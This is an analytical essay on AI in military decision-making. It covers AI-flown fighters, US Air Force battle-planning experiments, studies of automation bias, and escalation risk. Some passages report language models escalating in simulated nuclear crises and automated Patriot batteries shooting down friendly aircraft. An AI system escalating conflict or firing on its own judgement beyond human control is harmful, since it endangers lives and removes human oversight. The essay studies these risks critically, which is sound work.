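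According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, DARPA put AI assistants in fighter cockpits some years ago, and at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

Combat at long range is a better test of tactics. Two fighters 50 km apart, closing at a combined 600 metres a second, take about 83 seconds to meet, so an advantage of a fifth of a second in reaction time hardly matters. The pilots have to choose when to turn, fire and leave without knowing exactly what the other aircraft can detect.

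Saab, the Swedish company that makes the Gripen E fighter, and Helsing, a German defence software company, tested AI in a real fighter in May and June 2025. Over three flights, Helsing's Centaur software flew a Gripen E through simulated long-range fights and told the onboard pilot when to fire. In one flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. The companies called the demonstration successful but did not announce a score, so the flights do not show whether Centaur chose better than a fighter pilot would have.

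The US Air Force is testing uncrewed combat aircraft that are meant to fly alongside human pilots. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot gave broad tactical instructions and the jet's software worked out how to carry them out, including manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force plans to have 500 such aircraft ready for combat by 2032.

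This is close to what DARPA wanted in 2020, when the head of its dogfighting programme, Colonel Dan Javorsek, hoped that AI would handle dogfights while the pilot on board supervised several aircraft. But no score was published for the October test, and Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reported that the Air Force had not disclosed which manoeuvres or combat tasks the jet performed, so it is unclear how hard the software's part of the work was.

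### Battle planning against the clock

Planning depends much less on reflexes than flying does. In 2025 the US Air Force held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams, mostly from private companies, built tools for one part of battle management, and military staff tried them in simulated operations.

The Air Force's DASH 1 experiment compared people with and without AI tools. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that people decided seven times faster with the tools and found three times as many valid solutions. But the crews worked first without AI, then with it on a similar scenario, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or an easier scenario. The Air Force could have separated these effects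 by having half the crews use the tools first.

The DASH 2 experiment in July 2025 focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in about eight seconds. That is about 320 seconds per option for people and 0.8 seconds for AI, a difference of about 400-fold. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, put the speed-up at only sixteenfold, but he and Claude were probably timing different things.

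They also described the software's quality very differently. Ohlund said that it made errors about as often as people did. Claude said that some of its options would not work, and The War Zone reported his example of a tool that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Both could be right, because a tool that errs as often as people but produces more options will also produce more bad ones. Ohlund said that about 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that one correction to the code would have raised this above 90 per cent.

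A missed cloud layer is harder to catch than an absurd error, because the rest of the plan may be sensible. Claude blamed the teams' two-week limit for coding and expected later tools to do better. He still wanted a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check the options and make the decision.

### The 97 per cent in DASH 3

DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the most widely quoted result. Staff from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom planned responses to unfamiliar problems, such as a disabled Navy ship drifting at sea or a strange electromagnetic signal. According to the Air Force's account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, people took about 19 minutes per course of action, and 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". Machine recommendations were up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same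 standard. If "90 per cent faster" means 90 per cent less time, the fastest recommendations took just under two minutes. Ohlund also spoke of plans in under one minute.

Ohlund himself gave much of the reason for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants' usual networks and weapons data are secret, so they used unclassified substitutes. A score of 48 per cent under those conditions is a poor estimate of how an experienced staff would do at its own job.

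The data was new to the machines too. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, but the best tools did not. Better memory is a real advantage in war, though a good reference display might give a staff officer some of the same benefit. As with the dogfight, then, a better result does not establish that the machine had better judgement.

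The quoted planning time also leaves out work by the company behind the best tool, which had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form the software could use. If this took one person eight hours and each machine plan then saved 18 minutes, it would take 27 plans to make up the preparation time. A headquarters that used the same data for weeks would save much more time than the preparation took, but one whose data changed every few hours might not.

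Comparing the best of several tools with typical human performance is also unfair to the people. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce 30 options, and each option has an 80 per cent chance of being viable. Luck alone would typically raise the highest tool's score to about 90 per cent. The Air Force's account gives neither the tools' average score nor the best human crew's score.

The gap in viability between 97 and 48 per cent may also matter less in practice than it appears, because a commander needs only one plan that works. If a staff offers three options and each independently has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one is. This helps only if the commander can recognise which one it is, and the chances may not be independent, because a crew that misunderstands a weapon may put the same mistake in all three.

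The most specific error Claude described in DASH 2 was a failure to allow for cloud. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced some of its effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays. The 97 per cent is therefore weak evidence that anyone had fixed that kind of error. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

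### Who judged the plans, and whether an enemy fought back

Breaking Defense attributes the scoring of DASH 3 to "the Air Force", which also ran the project. Neither the Breaking Defense report nor the official account names the judges or says whether they knew which plans came from software. Knowing this could make a judge more or less forgiving of an unusual machine plan. A stronger design would have experienced officers from outside the project score the plans without knowing who wrote them.

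The measure is fairly narrow. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains that a "viable" plan is essentially one that could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. A strike plan can meet those limits and still fail because the enemy moves its air defences when the first bomber takes off. DASH 2 had a simulated enemy, but the published accounts of these experiments describe no team of people trying to defeat the plans. The essay also warns that an enemy could feed a planning system decoys and false signals without breaking into its software.

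DASH 3 therefore compared two ways of preparing options, not two commanders. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. He has also pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to launch a space or cyber attack and prepares such options for a general. The experiments are good evidence that software can speed up this staff work, but they provide much less evidence about whether it could do the general's job.

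Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force researcher, told the Dayton Daily News that human–machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. Testing that would require giving the same problems to people, machines, and people with machines. DASH 1 compared people with human–machine teams, and the headline figures from DASH 3 compare people with machines. Neither comparison shows whether a team outperforms a machine alone. If a human reviewer improved on the best tool's 97 per cent, that would support Frost's claim. If the reviewer only added minutes, that would support Hill and Gerras's argument that people become a bottleneck.

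### MASH and the July 2026 experiment

In May 2026 the Air Force combined several tools in an experiment called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. One tool suggested possible actions against a target, another ranked the forces that could carry them out, and another built a full course of action around those forces, adding whatever support the main force needed. The tools came from different teams, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

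In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, on how much time the tool saved. A week earlier, his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task. With the tool, they completed five or six in about that time, or roughly 8 to 12 minutes each. This gain is far smaller than the 400-fold difference in DASH 2, probably because Sochia was describing a whole job that still involved people, while the larger figure covers only generating options. Sochia's kind of measurement is more useful to a commander waiting for a plan.

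It is still one officer's account. His team had also had a week to get used to the work, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The developers sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments, so the evaluators had helped to shape the software they were evaluating. Henley gives no viability score. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said early trends matched the previous successes, but data analysis was still under way.

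Another DASH experiment in July 2026 came closer to the problems of command. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during the operation. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where people have to weigh one loss against another. Henley gives no figures for speed or viability. Viability would be harder to score for such problems, because two competent judges could disagree about which loss was worth accepting.

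### Reading six thousand options

Faster planning tools also leave people with more to read. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that two companies' tools in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. If an officer spent 20 seconds on each solution, reading 6,000 would take about 33 hours, so keeping up with one tool would require 34 officers. Reading the roughly 300 options for a single problem would take about 100 minutes, while people needed 16 minutes to write three of their own.

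Nobody would use the tool that way. The software ranked its options, so an officer could read only the best few. The time then depends on how many that is and how carefully the officer reads:

| Options read per problem | 20 problems, at 20 seconds per option | 20 problems, at 2 minutes per option |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 33 hours | 200 hours |
| Top 10 | 67 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Top 3 | 20 minutes | 2 hours |

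An officer can easily read the top three options for 20 seconds each, but those are only 1 per cent of the options, and the ranking has already excluded the rest. Twenty seconds may also be too short to notice that a weapon's sensor cannot see through the forecast cloud. At two minutes per option, one officer would fall behind even with three options, and two officers could just keep up.

Ranking also protects less against bad options than it seems to, because the top options can share the same error. Suppose each of the top three has a 70 per cent chance of being valid, like the recommendations of the tool that Ohlund mentioned. If their errors are independent, at least one of the three will be flawed about 66 per cent of the time, but all three will be flawed less than 3 per cent of the time, so the officer would nearly always have a sound option. But if the tool has left cloud out of its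 calculations, its errors are not independent. On a cloudy day all three options could use the wrong weapon, and so could most of the 297 that the officer never saw.

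## Experiments and war games on human checking and escalation

An officer who reviews a machine's recommendations helps only by catching the bad ones in time. People can err in two opposite ways: accepting a recommendation without adequate checking, called automation bias, or rejecting one they should trust, called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a fatal example of algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

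### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a limit of either 10 or 7 seconds and no clear view of the whole aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

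Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes switches to the right answer, so it measures the influence of the advice rather than the rate of mistakes. Participants probably switched nearly half the time when the advice contradicted them, because random advice contradicts a person in about half of rounds and people have little reason to switch when it agrees with them.

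People who knew a little about AI followed its advice most often. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, and then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

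Switching was sometimes reasonable. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by following an adviser. A trained aircraft spotter would have more accuracy to lose by switching.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of time pressure alone. After AI advice, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but both the time limit and how much of the aircraft they could see varied, so either could explain the difference. Horowitz and Kahn did not try to separate the two because earlier research had already linked time constraints to automation bias.

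### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent.

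Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of their practice answers right against 52 per cent for the civilians. The analysis adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

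The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made hardly any difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-adjusted trust. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate, because the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random. An officer could likewise trust a system more because of a manufacturer's assurance, even if the system is no more accurate.

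Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the trials counted. This probably exaggerates how averse people were, because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and keeping the answer in such a round is not a rejection. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of an AI adviser, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, which is close to the 516 they counted.

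The design tests only how people respond to advice they receive, whether right or wrong. It cannot show what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm, because participants always answered before any advice came. In a headquarters, the reviewer may never get to assess a missile that the software doesn't flag.

### Reversing a decision to kill

People deferred to a robot much more often in a simulated drone war. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, for as long as they liked, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they then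 answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed, although its answers were random. In an online version with 423 people, they did so in 67.3 per cent. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 65.0 per cent online. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and 41.3 per cent online, where it was worse than guessing.

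The robot's appearance had little effect. People reversed their first answer 65.1 per cent of the time even when the robot had no human shape and only displayed its answer in a text box. They were more likely to do so when they had felt unsure.

Participants' deference to the robot was more reasonable than the results suggest. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of five and their own at 2.85. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time, and believes the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, should defer to it when they disagree. Their mistake was to believe the robot was competent, and the experiment gave them no feedback that could correct that belief.

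Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. But if a person was right 65 per cent of the time, a robot that was right 80 per cent of the time would still disagree with them in 41 per cent of trials. That is about five disagreements in 12 trials instead of six, a difference too small to notice.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedure. The participants were university volunteers and people online, and their mistakes harmed no one. The participants seem to have taken the task seriously, since they were less willing to reverse an answer when they had first identified civilians. The study is good evidence that people defer to a machine they wrongly believe is competent, but a poor basis for estimating how often a trained drone crew would do so.

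### Why less time means more deference

Holbrook's participants could think as long as they wanted, but the symbol had gone, so they had nothing left to examine. The cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide, which may partly explain why the cadets resisted bad advice so much better. Time helps reviewers mainly by letting them gather evidence that does not come from the machine.

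Suppose a machine that is right nine times in ten identifies a track as hostile. The odds that it is right are then 9 to 1. A human reviewer can look at the raw radar display, and each look takes two seconds and gives an impression that is right seven times in ten. If the looks are independent, each one that contradicts the machine divides the odds by 7/3:

| Looks that contradict the machine | Seconds used | Odds that the machine is right |
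|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.7 to 1 |

If firing wrongly and failing to fire are equally bad, the reviewer should overrule the machine only after three looks that contradict it. Even a careful, well-trained officer with four seconds has time for only two, so nothing they see could justify overruling it. They should therefore approve every recommendation, and their approval provides no protection.

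The problem gets worse as the machine gets more accurate. If the machine is right 99 times in 100, the reviewer needs six contradicting looks, which take 12 seconds. The ship had only 10 seconds against the faster missile. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

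Real looks at a display are not fully independent either. A reviewer who knows that the machine has called a track hostile may read an ambiguous echo as hostile, which is Boyd's point about orientation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's answer, or showing the answer only when they ask for it. This might help, but participants in these experiments had already committed to an answer before the advice came, and many still deferred to the machine. Either approach also takes time, which is scarce in a fast engagement.

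The threshold changes if one error is much worse than the other. A crew that thinks destroying an airliner is far worse than taking a hit might hold fire after a single contradicting look. So people could still make a useful check in four seconds, but only if they had decided beforehand how much doubt should stop a shot.

### A reviewer who agrees 99 per cent of the time

A high rate of agreement with a machine looks like rubber-stamping, but it may be exactly what a good reviewer should produce. Suppose a targeting program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 980 are sound. Nineteen of the errors would waste a missile on an empty building, and one would hit a hospital. A reviewer who agrees 99 per cent of the time rejects ten recommendations, and the value of the review depends on which ten:

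| Recommendations rejected | Errors caught | Sound strikes blocked | Hospital spared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten empty buildings | 10 | 0 | No |
| Ten at random | 0.2 on average | 9.8 on average | 1 chance in 100 |
| The hospital and nine sound targets | 1 | 9 | Yes |

A reviewer who rejects ten strikes on empty buildings halves the number of errors, while one who rejects ten recommendations at random mostly blocks sound strikes. A reviewer who prevents a strike on a hospital but wrongly blocks nine others may do the most good, though how much depends on what those nine strikes would have achieved. In missile defence, blocking a single shot could lead to the loss of the ship.

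Disagreeing with the program more often can make decisions less accurate overall. If the reviewer judged every target independently, with the 77 per cent accuracy that the cadets had in practice, and overruled the program at every disagreement, the reviewer would catch about 15 of the 20 errors but block about 225 sound strikes. Overall accuracy would fall from 98 to 77 per cent. A reviewer who is less accurate than the program therefore has to be selective about overruling it, and is most useful when they have information the program lacks, such as that a hospital moved into the building yesterday.

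Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites research by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in which human–machine teams did worse than the most capable humans or AI would have done alone. Elizabeth Frost, the Air Force researcher, expected such teams to outperform any person or machine alone, but this research is evidence against that as a general rule. A team can still beat the machine if the human catches errors that the machine tends to make, but someone has to test whether the human does.

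To test whether human review works, a headquarters would have to slip known errors, including a few serious ones, into the queue of machine recommendations and count how many the reviewer caught at the pace of real operations. It would also have to count the sound recommendations that the reviewer blocked. Measuring how often the reviewer agrees with the machine cannot replace these counts. The same test would show whether an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds is actually checking it.

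### What officers say about trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers who may have to work with these systems. They were at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks the United States draws its future generals and admirals. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes an experiment in which they rated their trust in an AI technology, and their support for it, from one to five. Different groups read that it would make either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a description that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight.

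Officers trusted strategic AI least when it was under machine oversight, at 18.8 per cent below the baseline. Under human oversight, their trust in it was 10.5 per cent below the baseline. Their support for tactical AI under machine oversight was about 6.5 per cent above the baseline, although they trusted it less than they supported it.

Lushenko considers this mismatch a serious problem and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they dislike. But supporting a system without fully trusting it can be reasonable. A captain may doubt an automated missile defence and still want it switched on because the crew would be too slow. Lushenko also suggests that officers expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, which fits this explanation. He describes the respondents as a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for the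 armed forces as a whole.

Lushenko's 2026 article reports another survey from the same month, in which each officer rated nine imaginary systems with randomly varied features. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.68 for systems in which a human and a machine shared control and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, a difference of just over a third of a step on the original five-point scale.

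Expected civilian deaths mattered much more. At the highest level of civilian casualties, average trust fell to 0.47. Officers also trusted the most precise systems more than the least precise ones (0.70 compared with 0.59). These officers therefore cared about human control, but cared more about what the system would do. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference to their trust. The prediction that rivalry will push armed forces to remove humans could still be right, because governments can order officers to use systems they do not trust.

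How much people say they trust AI is a poor guide to how well they check its advice. The cadets and civilians in the aircraft test had almost the same average trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59, yet the civilians followed wrong advice more than twice as often. In the analysis by Kahn and colleagues, attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow it when it was wrong. An armed force that wants to know whether its officers will catch a machine's mistakes should therefore watch them review recommendations instead of relying on a questionnaire.

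People's accounts of their own independence have the same weakness. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, participants often doubted a robot adviser. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and none described following it blindly. But someone who gives way to a machine may sincerely believe they decided for themselves. People may also resist a machine's moral advice more than its identification of a target. Lushenko admits that his survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a real crisis, which could make officers behave differently from how they say they would.

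### When fast systems face each other

So far the machine has been an adviser. If both sides let machines act, the machines can react to each other many times before a person understands what is happening. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, describes the fear of "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons leads to escalation that nobody intended.

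Suppose two programs exchange electronic attacks, and every two seconds one of them answers the other's last attack with 20 per cent more force. After a minute there have been 30 responses, and the force has grown by a factor of 1.2³⁰, or about 237. If each response were instead 10 per cent weaker than the last, the exchange would shrink to about 4 per cent of its original strength in the same minute. Speed magnifies whatever tendency the two programs' rules produce together, but does not cause escalation by itself. An officer who needs a minute to understand the situation has no time to correct it.

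Each side could test its own program and still miss this escalation, because it depends on both programs. Escalation with physical weapons would be slower, since drones take time to fly and missiles run out. Cyber and electronic attacks have fewer such limits.

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) used a war game to explore the problem at RAND, an American research organisation. According to the abstract, machine decision-making can lead to inadvertent escalation, partly because it is fast and differs from human understanding. Other causes given in the abstract are inexperience with autonomous systems and many countries' willingness to use them.

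Deterrence has traditionally depended on people understanding other people, and according to RAND's key findings, machines add further relationships. A government that moves a fleet as a warning has to consider both how the enemy's leaders will interpret the move and how their software will classify it. If the software treats every approaching fleet as an attack, the warning may start the war it was meant to prevent. A human commander might recognise the warning, though commanders have misread signals too.

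The game is better evidence that such escalation could happen than of how likely it is. No machine in 2020 could command a force, so anyone designing a game about one had to assume how it would behave. Wong and colleagues recommended further war games at the operational and strategic levels, and studies of how likely new weapons and ways of using them are to cause escalation.

### Language models in simulated crises

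Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the decisions of language models and national-security experts in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a war game about a fictional conflict between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. The results also depended on which model was used.

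When the models simulated a discussion among several players, the players hardly interacted. The models also could not reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and personal preferences. Lamparth and colleagues advised against using language models for such decisions in the real world. These findings concern models from 2024, and newer ones may do better at both tasks.

Nobody knows which actions would have been best in an imaginary war, and experts disagree among themselves, so the disagreements do not show that the models chose worse than the experts. Two moves are also too few to show a spiral, because each side hardly has time to react to the other's reaction. The study gives better grounds for caution about replacing one model with another, since a headquarters that changed its software might unintentionally change its policy.

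Kenneth Payne once expected "warbots" to be limited strategists. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he placed some of the most capable models available in simulated nuclear crises. He describes their reasoning as sophisticated, which counts against the idea that machines can only handle tactics. However, sophisticated reasoning does not guarantee good judgement. A model could reason about its opponent's beliefs, plan a bluff several moves ahead and still start a nuclear war that a less sophisticated player would have avoided.

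Payne also discusses survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control. An enemy may doubt that a president would order a nuclear strike in retaliation, but has less reason to doubt a machine that will launch one automatically. This gives a government a motive to remove the human even if decisions would be no better. Doing so would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

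Simulated crises have limits that better models will not remove. No one dies if a model launches a simulated missile, and a model may behave differently when a scenario looks like a game. It may also choose differently in the same crisis if told to win at any cost rather than to protect civilians, so researchers need to vary the wording of its instructions before they treat a choice as the model's own tendency.

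The number of games matters too, because a model can make different choices each time it plays. If it escalates in seven games out of ten, its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. A hundred turns within those ten games would not narrow the range as much as a hundred separate games, because an early threat influences later turns in the same game.

These simulations also concern decisions by presidents and general staffs, who may have hours to make them. A language model's choices in a nuclear crisis are weak evidence of how a trained controller would behave when defending a ship in ten seconds. Testing for a flash war would require running both sides' actual control software against each other at full speed, and rival armed forces are unlikely to share that software.

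## What systems used in combat show

For more than 40 years, some weapons have been able to fire without waiting for a person. In 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a six-barrelled gun with its own radar, as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, Phalanx searches for fast objects coming towards the ship, identifies which are threats, fires at them and checks whether it hit them. The radar tracks the bullets as well as the missile, so the gun can correct its aim as it fires.

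The Phalanx gun is effective to about 1.5 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds, and one flying at 850 metres a second takes less than two. A crew that had to approve each burst would usually approve it too late. US officials told CNN that in January 2024 a missile fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. If the missile was flying at 300 metres a second, it would have been about five seconds from the ship.

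Tank crews have even less time to react. Trophy, an Israeli system, uses radar panels on the tank to detect an incoming rocket and fires a burst of metal at it. It made its first combat interception near Gaza in 2011. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 150 metres away, at an average of 250 metres a second, arrives in 0.6 seconds. A person takes about 0.2 seconds just to press a button, and a tank crew would first have to notice the rocket and judge that it was going to hit.

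Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, works at much longer range. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, describes its settings in *Army of None* (2018). In most of them, a person has to act before a missile leaves the ship. In Auto-Special mode, Aegis fires by itself at any track that matches rules the crew has switched on. The crew can still stop it, and no missile can launch until someone turns a key-operated switch. A rule might cover tracks that travel faster than 250 metres a second, head straight for the ship, do not identify themselves as friendly and fly below 100 metres, a limit that would exclude a climbing airliner.

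War on the Rocks describes automated air defences as acting only "within a narrow envelope" that people have set in advance, which is largely why armed forces tolerate them. Few harmless objects fly low and straight at a warship at nearly the speed of sound. Phalanx on ships and Trophy on tanks can engage only what comes close, and crews can switch them off when no attack is likely. Holding fire is also dangerous for the people aboard. Aegis has a longer range, so its safety depends more on how carefully crews write its rules and when they switch them on.

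Accidents have happened even inside these limits. In February 1991 the Phalanx on USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at chaff, the metallic strips that ships release to confuse radar. The chaff came from the battleship USS Missouri, which was two or three miles away, well beyond the gun's effective range, but was still hit by four rounds. In a 1996 exercise the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was clear, and the gun then aimed at the aircraft instead of the target. The two airmen ejected and survived.

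Automatic firing, however fast, is also useless against an attack that the sensors miss. In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the Army found that American and allied forces intercepted most of the Iranian attacks but nobody detected this drone.

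### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and military aircraft used. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, in its assigned airway. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship fired two missiles and destroyed it. All 290 people aboard died, 66 of them children.

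The USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, had a combat system called Aegis that recorded what the ship's sensors picked up. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code. Crew members remembered it descending towards them and transmitting a military code they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that an operator had probably left his identification equipment trained on the airfield the flight had left, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. An operator also checked a list of commercial flights and missed Flight 655.

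The crew challenged the aircraft repeatedly by radio. Most of the calls went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The rest went out on a civilian emergency frequency, but they were addressed to an unidentified Iranian aircraft, and the pilots may not have realised that the calls were meant for them. The captain took the silence as another sign of hostility. The captain of another American warship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

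Fogarty wrote that "stress, task-fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". Someone had reported an F-14 early on, and the crew fitted later information to that report. Boyd saw this danger in a wrong orientation. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed the lack of time. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after first learning of a possible threat.

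That is more than seven times as long as the 29 seconds that a sea-skimming missile at 850 metres a second would allow. The captain would have had time to ask an operator to read out the altitude twice, ten seconds apart, and see that it was rising. But the captain was also directing a gun battle, and the ship's large displays did not show altitude. Operators had to call it up on a small screen as a number, which did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The number was correct but easy to misread under stress.

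A machine might have avoided this mistake, depending on its rules. If it had been allowed to fire only at descending tracks, it would have spared the airliner. But a rule that allowed fire at any aircraft from Bandar Abbas that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles would have destroyed it, without the crew's hesitation. The case is good evidence that people misjudge machine data when they are hurried and afraid, but much weaker evidence that the ship should have fired automatically, because a crew that expected an attack would also have chosen the rules.

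### Patriot, 2003

In the invasion of Iraq 15 years later, the machine made the first mistake. On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot air defence system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew believed their battery was the target. They interrogated the aircraft electronically, received no reply identifying it as friendly and fired, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

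A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover many models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was also working largely by itself because its communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not easily compare their picture of the airspace with other units'. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited. Their training had taught them to recognise generic threats but had hardly covered false alarms.

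On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Scharre, the trigger was a false track of a ballistic missile. The person who ordered the launchers made ready in case of a real attack did not intend to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance and reported in a 2005 summary that the system operated largely automatically and that "operators were trained to trust the system's software". This suited the attack Patriot's designers expected, with many missiles arriving at once, but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. During the period the board examined, allied forces flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles.

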